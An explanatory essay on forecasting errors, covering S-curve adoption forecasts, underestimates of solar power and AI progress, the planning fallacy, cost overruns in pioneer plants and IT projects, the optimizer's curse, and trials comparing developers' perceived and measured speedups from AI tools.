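The number of people using a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when most of the people who will ever adopt it have done so. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

*N*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *N* is the number or share of users at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed of growth, and *m* is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

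A forecaster who fits this curve to early data is estimating *K* from a period when it has almost no effect. Well before the midpoint, growth is almost exponential, and a high ceiling reached late looks the same as a low ceiling reached early. The table shows two technologies with the same growth speed, *r* = 0.5. Technology A has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its midpoint in year 10, while B has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint after about 8.6 years.

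| Year | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 49.8% |

In year 4, A and B differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary errors in counting users could easily hide. By year 20, A has twice as many users as B. One slow year in the early data, perhaps because of a parts shortage, could lead the forecaster to choose B's curve when the technology is following A's.

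In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) used simulated data to study how large these errors are. He found that standard methods of fitting the curve put the ceiling too low on average, and could do so even when the data covered 30% of the curve. The estimates also varied widely between simulations. A forecaster who has no doubts about a technology can therefore still underestimate its spread by using a standard method on the available data.

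Wagenvoort then compiled 120 historical cases of growth, some going back centuries. They did not follow the logistic curve, which is symmetric about its midpoint. An asymmetric curve predicted later data better, and it explained nearly 95% of the variation across all the technologies with a single setting for its shape. He used what the cases had in common to build a method that forecasts ranges as well as single values. In tests on past data, the ranges were well calibrated.

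The method's ranges for energy in 2050 show how imprecise a calibrated forecast can be. For solar power, the middle forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90% range runs from 13 to 470. For wind power, which has a more predictable path, the middle forecast is about 5 petawatt-hours and the range is 4 to 17.

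However, Wagenvoort kept only cases with data covering the complete S-curve, so the 120 cases are unlikely to include technologies that stalled soon after launch. The regularities he found describe how successful technologies spread, rather than new technologies in general. Someone assessing a new product with a thousand users also needs to consider how many products with a thousand users get much further.

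### Forecasts that were too slow

Official forecasts of solar power are the best-known case of underestimating a technology's spread. For years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA) showed annual installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing. By 2024 the world was adding 452 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, compared with 114 for wind and 0.2 for geothermal, according to Mueller and colleagues.

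The IEA says its scenarios show what would follow from particular policies and are not predictions. This is a fair defence of any one scenario, since governments did adopt stronger policies, but it is less convincing for a series of reports that all erred in the same direction, especially if readers used them as forecasts. The problem goes beyond the IEA. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) explains that many energy projections describe the best path under given conditions, and that even those meant to be realistic often fail to match what happens. Wagenvoort found that nearly all the scenarios in the UN climate panel's latest assessment have less solar power in 2050 than his middle forecast.

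Forecasters have also underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

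Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts. Three of the questions asked how well the best AI system would score by June 2025 on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual results, including the expert figures that the institute published in September 2025.

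| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four forecasts, scored as yes-or-no predictions, give Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind them all. But however closely the results were linked, the implied chance of all four could not exceed the superforecasters' lowest probability, 2.3%.

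The superforecasters were therefore badly wrong about AI, although their methods had worked well in other areas. This may be because they relied on past rates of change, which usually makes forecasts more accurate but fails when the rate increases.

Someone who underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise might still be right to expect slow adoption, because test scores don't measure use. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes such a forecast in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), an essay that Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published in translation. He expects AI to be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years, because whole jobs demand more reliability than current systems offer and because organisations have to change how they operate. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95% accurate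 in 1997. Consumers gained little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

Acemoglu makes this forecast even though he wrote, in questions he posted in October 2026, that current models undoubtedly have impressive capabilities. Gans (2026) collected the questions in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. RIA Novosti reported that month that Acemoglu had also warned of serious damage to the labour market if AI development continues on its present course. His figure of 5% is at least clear enough to check in 2036. Until then, speech recognition is one example of slow adoption to weigh against the faster ones, and the errors on AI tests are a reason to put a wide range around any such number.

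### Hype or narrow ranges?

There is also some evidence of hype. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* followed up 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. After 10 to 15 years, only four had annual sales above $10 billion. A 2002 review judged that more than 40% of the predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 had come true. The two figures are based on different tests of success, though, and $10 billion is a high bar. The magazine also did not say how likely each breakthrough was, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated its forecasts were.

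There is also some evidence of optimism in health forecasts, but it is thin. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 15 exercises that tried to identify important health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead, 13 of which consulted experts. It cites an analysis of German and Austrian surveys in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were also the most optimistic. But the review's initial search found only two studies that had checked whether such forecasts came true. In one, cancer specialists were good at spotting drugs that would have little impact, but erred towards caution by missing 37% of the drugs that hospitals needed guidance on.

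The direction of error therefore depends on the forecast. Magazine editors choose technologies because they sound exciting, so their lists will contain many disappointments. Energy analysts mostly study technologies that have survived long enough to have a cost record, and solar power was one of the most successful of these. Neither group's forecasts are a random sample, so combining them would not show whether forecasters are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

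The answer also depends on whether one counts the forecasts that were too high or compares total sales with the total forecast. A forecaster might expect ten new technologies to reach sales of $5 billion each. If nine reach $0.5 billion and one reaches $100 billion, the forecaster was too optimistic about nine of the ten. But total sales were $104.5 billion against a forecast of $50 billion, so the forecaster was too pessimistic on average. Forecasts can be too high for most technologies and still too low on average when a few technologies do extremely well.

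Forecasters give ranges that are too narrow more consistently than they err towards optimism or pessimism. The experts on energy costs did so even though their middle estimates were too pessimistic. The same happens outside technology. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75% of the time, but on average these contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The pandemic turned out worse than most of them had predicted. The 2014 Ebola outbreak turned out milder than experts had predicted, and their ranges were again too narrow.

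Too narrow a range can lead to bad decisions whether the forecast is too high or too low. A company that expects a battery to cost between $80 and $90 may sign a ten-year contract at $85, then overpay if the price drops to $50. With a range of $45 to $125, it might have signed for two years and kept the option to switch. Training can improve people's calibration, but it would not correct a middle estimate that is regularly too high or too low. This bias is more serious in organisations' plans for their own projects, which run over budget and behind schedule far more often than they finish early or under budget.

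## Why do new systems cost more and take longer than planned?

People often expect their own project to finish on time and within budget, even when they know that similar projects did not. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. It goes further than ordinary optimism because the planners already have reason to doubt the plan.

### The inside view and the outside view

The standard example is a school textbook project that Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s, he put together a team to write a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to deliver a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

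Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, yet his own written estimate had been close to everyone else's. The team talked for a few minutes and then carried on as before. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

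The team had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of their own case. They knew how many chapters remained and how long the first two had taken. But those chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team wrote them when enthusiasm was highest. Nobody could have predicted the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic muddles that followed. Fox's answer was based on the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and that record already includes the effects of such events.

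One story proves little, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. In an earlier telling, in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (Kahneman, 2007), he admitted that he had told the story so often that he might be remembering the story rather than the event. When a listener suggested that Fox had written down two years out of tact, Kahneman insisted that Fox had not connected what he knew with what he was predicting. Experiments can test whether people make this mistake.

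### Why people disregard their own delays

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada, all in their final semester, when they would submit their honours theses. Each gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55.5 days on average to submit.

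| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

These averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

Just over half the students missed even their worst-case forecasts, which is stronger evidence of bad judgement than their late average. A thesis can run months late but cannot finish months early, so even someone who correctly names the single most likely date will usually be late on average. A second study also found overconfidence when students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or mending a bicycle. They were 74% sure, on average, of finishing their academic tasks by the predicted time, but only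 37% of them did.

The thesis predictions still correlated 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A manager who receives time estimates for several projects may therefore be able to tell which will take longest, even if every estimate is too low.

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might arise, and 7% were about the past, mostly earlier successes. The predictions closely followed the students' deadlines, which they rarely mentioned, so thinking aloud does not reveal everything behind a prediction.

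The students remembered earlier delays but explained them away. They blamed their own late work on causes that were more temporary and more specific to one task than the causes they gave for a friend's. Such explanations can be true and still mislead. Suppose a project faces 20 unrelated risks, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious delay. The manager is right that the one that caused last year's delay will probably not do so again, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will cause a serious delay is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

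In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether remembering past delays would correct the forecasts. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

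| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished in time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected past work to this exercise | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference by itself. Connecting the past to the present removed the bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some became too pessimistic. The third group may have improved just because they imagined events unfolding more slowly. No group did that without also thinking about the past, so this explanation was not tested separately.

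### Predictions for other people, and in front of them

Buehler and colleagues then asked 123 other students to predict when members of the first group would finish the exercise. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the first group had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8. The observers were too pessimistic, and their error was slightly larger than that of the first group, who were too optimistic.

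Almost half the observers mentioned the other person's record, while only 2% of the people doing the work mentioned their own. But information about the past explains only part of the difference. Observers who saw only the other person's plans still predicted 8.0 days. Observers were also about four times as likely to think of obstacles. They were judging whether a prediction was believable, while the person making it was planning how to get the work done.

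Predictions can also depend on who will hear them. In *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, 2006), some participants predicted aloud, to an experimenter they knew, how long a task would take, while others gave their predictions anonymously. Only the spoken predictions showed the usual overoptimism, and the anonymous ones corresponded more closely to the actual times.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result from the study of everyday tasks, in which Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions, and it made no difference. But those students were not anonymous, and people may want to look efficient to whoever receives their forecast, even if they know that person will later learn the truth. In an organisation, someone who announces a launch date in a meeting is more like the participants who spoke their predictions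 aloud.

### First-of-a-kind plants

One of the most detailed records of cost growth in new technology comes from RAND, an American research organisation. The US Department of Energy wanted to know how far to trust cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants, but too few existed to study. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) therefore collected data from 34 companies on 44 broadly similar plants for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Most of these plants used some new technology to process chemicals, oil or minerals.

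In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that these plants cost more than twice their initial estimates on average. A year after start-up, about half were producing less than 75% of their design output, and a quarter less than 50%. A plant that both costs twice as much as planned and produces 75% of its planned output has cost about 2.7 times as much as planned (2 ÷ 0.75) for each tonne it can produce.

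Companies tend to blame overruns on inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather or owners changing their requirements. Merrow and colleagues adjusted the costs for inflation and for changes in a plant's capacity or products, and concluded that none of these causes was the main one. Most of the variation in estimating errors depended on how new the technology was, how complex the plant was, and how much planners had decided about the site and the project when they made the estimate. Early estimates often assumed an imaginary site, "Anytown, U.S.A.", where building routinely appeared to cost less than at any real site.

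The companies chose which plants to submit, so the sample was not random. RAND asked for plants with new technology and told companies not to pick a plant just because it had gone wrong.

Planners could have identified most of these risks early. New technology is bound to bring surprises, but a planner who knows this can raise the estimate to allow for them. Surprises alone therefore don't explain why the planners' estimates were too low.

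### IT projects and the power-law tail

The record for IT projects looks quite different. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies and the rest from 29 companies, including software suppliers and consultancies that worked for many clients.

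For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers could divide the final cost by the estimate in the final business case. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners expected, and projects finished under budget about as often as over it. But the mean ratio was 1.8, an overrun of 80%. In the most extreme case, a small software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

The mean is so much higher because the distribution has a power-law tail, in which very large values become rarer only slowly. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the probability density at a ratio *x* is proportional to *x*^(−2.3). The exponent, 2.3, describes how quickly larger overruns become rarer, and a lower exponent would mean more extreme cases. The share of these projects with a ratio above *x* is

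share = (*x* ÷ 2)^(−1.3)

By this formula, 41% of the projects that pass twice their estimate also pass four times, and 5% pass 20 times.

The tail contained 495 projects, or 10.6% of the total. This share and the formula imply that about one IT project in 23 costs more than four times its estimate. Managers who assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, would expect far fewer. A bell curve centred on the estimate, with the same 10.6% of projects above twice the estimate, would put about one project in 11,000 above four times the estimate.

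The tail accounts for nearly all of the average overrun. In a power law with this exponent, the mean ratio in the tail is 2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7. If the other projects met their budgets on average, the overall mean would be

0.106 × 8.7 + 0.894 × 1 = 1.8

which matches the actual figure.

Because extreme overruns are rare, managers can study their company's record carefully and still underestimate the risk. If one project in 23 costs more than four times its estimate, a company that has completed ten unrelated projects has a 64% chance of never having had one that bad.

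Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun for IT projects "does not exist", because the exponent of the fitted curve falls below 2 for some of the most extreme cases, which makes the mean infinite. This is true of the curve but not literally of projects, since every organisation eventually stops paying. In practice, the result means that averages from small samples are unreliable and often too low.

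The researchers suggest that extreme overruns arise when a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it. To test whether this could produce a power law, they simulated a system of 300 components. One component had links to 75 others, and about half had no links. In each of 5,000 runs, an overrun started in a randomly chosen component and spread through the links. The resulting overruns had a similar tail. But the simulation assumed that every affected component overran by as much as the first, and the researchers had no data on how overruns spread in real projects.

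The true record may be worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to take part, and they were probably better than most at managing projects. The sample also excludes abandoned projects.

*Overspend?*, an earlier study by Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of the projects went more than 25% over budget, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%.

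The two studies are consistent, because "typical" means the median project, and the median overrun in the larger study was also zero. In both, a minority of projects with very large overruns made the risk much greater than the typical result suggests. Their agreement is not strong independent confirmation, though, because the same research group led both studies. Both also used US government records, so some projects may appear in both.

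RAND's initial estimates for pioneer plants also came from an earlier stage, during research and development, before anyone had designed the plant in detail. The IT estimates came from the final business case. The plants were more likely to use new technology than the IT projects were, but the cost of buying a familiar product can still be unpredictable. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about a quarter of standard software projects had large overruns, compared with 18% of projects to build custom software.

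### Mistake or deception?

A consortium called Toll Collect was due to start charging lorries electronically on German motorways in January 2003, but it had been too optimistic about the software, and the system did not start until 2005. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report in *Delusion and Deception* that the delay cost the government $244 million a month in lost revenue. Politicians and journalists called for the consortium to be prosecuted for deceiving the government. However, the failure of the forecast does not show whether it was an honest mistake or a lie.

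The first interpretation is that planners believe their forecasts. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and base their forecasts on the plan, neglecting the statistics of the past. The plan can also become an anchor, so managers who know something may go wrong add a contingency fund that is far too small. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that IT projects were three times as likely to have a large overrun if the people involved described them as unique. Those people may have ignored useful comparisons, but some of the projects may really have been more unusual and therefore riskier.

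Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. It is easiest when the people who want a project know more about it than those who pay for it. A city that wants a new transport system has to compete with other cities for national funds, and it may lose out if it gives an honest estimate and its rivals do not. The officials responsible may also have left their posts before anyone knows the final cost.

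The Sydney Opera House, the best-known example, opened ten years late and cost 102 million Australian dollars against a budget of 7 million. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, deliberately announced a low budget and had construction start before the designs were complete, because he feared losing the next election. He told his staff to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project.

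Companies that spend their own money have less reason to deceive themselves, but their departments still compete for it. Merrow and colleagues expected that some people promoting a technology would understate its cost, though less often than in government projects. They pointed out that an estimator has to price a specified pump reasonably, but can choose favourable assumptions about parts of a plant that nobody has specified. Vague plans therefore allow both honest optimism and deception, and we can't tell which was at work just because vague plans lead to larger overruns.

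The IT overruns could also come from a mistake closer to overprecision than to optimism. The estimates were usually for the "most likely" cost, which is well below the average cost when the distribution has a long tail of expensive projects. A planner could therefore estimate the most likely cost correctly, and the organisation would still have large overruns on average. The mistake would then lie with managers who treated the most likely cost as the average or forgot how much higher the cost could go.

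### The optimizer's curse

Overruns can also occur when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a company compares ten equally good systems that would each cost £1 million. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of £200,000. If the company chooses the system with the lowest estimate, it has probably underestimated that system's cost.

The size of the effect follows from the average value of the largest of several random errors. For *n* independent errors from a standard normal distribution, it is

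*E* = ∫ *x* · *n* · *φ*(*x*) · *Φ*(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

Here *Φ*(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that the other *n* − 1 errors are all below *x*, and *φ*(*x*) is the density of the bell curve at *x*. The result depends only on the number of options.

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

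With ten systems, the lowest estimate will on average be about £308,000 too low (1.54 × £200,000). The company will expect to pay about £692,000 but pay £1 million, an overrun of 45%. If it had compared the systems by their benefits instead, the highest estimate would be too high for the same reason, and the chosen system would deliver less than expected.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Choosing the best-looking option still makes sense, because the estimates help the company find a better system if the systems really differ. But it is a mistake to expect the chosen system to do as well as its estimate, just as a veterinary practice would be wrong to expect a normal week to go as well as its best trial week.

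The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because random errors are then less likely to decide which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* (2007) gives revised figures for choices among three options. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published, so the effect fades more slowly than they originally thought. The shortfall drops to 0.07 when the gaps are three standard deviations.

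Errors that affect every estimate equally do not add to the curse. If the company assumes too low a wage for all ten systems, every estimate will be too low, but the ranking will not change. The company will still overspend, because its estimates were too low before it chose.

### Critics of the overrun figures

Flyvbjerg's explanations have attracted strong criticism. *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) argued that his research on transport projects exaggerated overruns and did not show that delusion or deception caused them. One of its main objections concerns the estimate that researchers use as the starting point for measuring overruns.

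The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which earlier figure the final cost is compared with. Suppose a hospital's first proposal for a records system puts the cost at £4 million. The board approves it at £6 million, the hospital signs contracts worth £7.5 million, and the final cost is £8 million. The overrun is 100% from the proposal, 33% from the approval and 7% from the contracts. If the hospital added a patient app after approval, part of the final cost paid for something that was not in the original plan.

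Flyvbjerg and many co-authors replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They argued that researchers should consistently measure overrun from the estimate made at the decision to build, because decision makers relied on that estimate. They accused their critics of mixing different starting points and leaving out valid data. They also maintained that changes in scope and complexity are not root causes of overrun, because they are common enough for planners to expect.

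The reply is persuasive about where to start measuring overruns if the question is whether an estimate misled the people who approved a project, because contract prices are set after approval. RAND's results also show that changes in scope cannot explain every large overrun. The pioneer plants cost twice their initial estimates even after Merrow and colleagues had adjusted for such changes. But the critics are right that the cause of an overrun cannot be inferred from the overrun alone. Planners who failed to allow for common problems may have been optimistic or dishonest, or may have had too few comparable projects to learn from.

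The size of the problem also depends on which projects researchers examine. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg reports that nine out of ten very large projects go over budget, with no improvement in 70 years. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports milder results, with an average overrun of 16.5%. About a third of the Dutch projects finished up to 20% under budget, and results ranged from 40% under to 164% over. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary projects, including most IT projects.

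### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different things about forecasts and overruns, although in practice they can operate together.

| Evidence | Honest optimism | Strategic misrepresentation | Optimizer's curse alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' confidential cost forecasts | As low as the official ones | Higher than the official ones | As low as the official ones |
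| Cost estimates for rejected projects | Too low | Too low | Slightly too high on average |
| Overruns when there was only one option | Yes | Yes, if approval was in doubt | No |
| Effect of penalising planners for overruns | Probably small | Large | None |

The experiments provide the clearest evidence that optimism can arise without selection among projects. Buehler and colleagues assigned a single computer exercise, so the students were not choosing the most promising of several projects, and they were not competing for funds. Pezzo's results suggest that some of this optimism comes from wanting to make a good impression, which is milder than lying to win a contract but could affect a business plan in much the same way.

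For large projects, the most direct test of deception is to ask engineers for anonymous estimates before the official figure is announced, then compare both with the final cost. If the anonymous estimates were much more accurate, the organisation would have known more than it admitted. If both were equally wrong, lying would be less likely but still possible, because someone who has spent months arguing for a project may come to believe a figure that began as an exaggeration.

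The optimizer's curse is hard to identify because organisations rarely learn what rejected projects would have cost. They could have an independent team re-estimate every proposal. If the first estimates were unbiased, the new ones would be higher for the winner but slightly lower on average for the losers. Organisations could also check whether overruns increase with the number of proposals they compare. Such an increase would be weaker evidence of the curse, because more competition also gives people more reason to understate costs.

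All three explanations imply that the typical estimate should be too low, yet the median IT project met its budget. Managers may have stayed within budget by dropping features, which the cost figures would not show. Planners may also have allowed enough for ordinary problems but not for the rare project that goes badly wrong. In that case, the error is mainly in those rare projects, and anyone who studies only typical projects will miss it.

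These causes can also strengthen one another. In the example of the ten systems, suppose each supplier understates its cost by 10%, so the estimates average £900,000 instead of £1 million. If the company chose a system at random, the overrun would be 11%. If the suppliers were honest and the company chose the lowest estimate, it would be 45%. If the suppliers understated their costs and the company chose the lowest estimate, that estimate would average about £592,000 and the overrun would be 69%. Most of this overrun would remain even if every supplier told the truth, so an auditor would be wrong to blame all of it on dishonest suppliers.

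## Do people overestimate what a new tool will do for them?

A system can arrive on time and within budget and still do less for its buyers than they expected. Researchers can seldom study such errors because few organisations record the benefit they expect, and fewer measure it afterwards. AI tools are an exception, since several teams have asked people how much time a tool would save and then timed the work. People overestimated the savings in the studies that made this comparison most directly. The evidence about whole firms is much weaker.

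### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and each task took about two hours.

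The developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because AI can make people look more productive without helping them, for example by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available in early 2025.

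The researchers measured the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
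| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. But the developers' beliefs lie far outside that interval, so the evidence is stronger for a gap between belief and measurement than for a slowdown.

The developers misjudged the effect of the tool, but they could tell long tasks from short ones, as could the students who predicted when they would submit their theses. The developers' time forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

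The developers could have missed this because nobody did the same task both ways. A developer who fixed a bug in two hours with AI had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have judged how hard the work felt instead of how long it took. That would be attribute substitution, but the trial did not test this.

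Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism, which may have led developers to use AI where it did not help. The others were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of the developers' unwritten knowledge. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

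The outside experts had reasons for their optimism. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, but on exercises the researchers had set. An expert who relied on those results was using the outside view with the wrong comparison cases. All 88 experts were also forecasting a single result, so their shared error is much weaker evidence of bias than 88 separate mistakes would be.

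### The slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR reports these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time. Both results point to faster work, although both intervals include no effect.

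METR considers the results unreliable because many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer holds back those two, the measured saving will be only 10%.

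METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured. But a developer's refusal to work without AI shows only that the developer expects a large benefit, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

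METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence of faster work. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

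The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure describes a company's progress rather than the time its staff spend on tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the trials. Even so, the 19% slowdown is no longer a sound measure of AI's effect on programming, because it describes experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well.

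### How much faster do users feel?

The gap between felt and measured speed still matters because many organisations judge AI tools by asking their staff. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also used three versions of a question about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

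People can honestly report a large gain in speed and a much smaller gain in value from the same tool. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. AI cuts the main analysis from 40 hours to 30, and the researcher spends the other ten hours making charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But nobody would have made those charts without AI. If they are worth only as much as four hours of the main analysis, the researcher's work is 1.1 times as valuable as before.

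The survey shows some signs of exaggeration. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too cautious. We can't tell which, because the survey didn't measure outcomes.

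METR (2026) raised the same problem when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about their use of its models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

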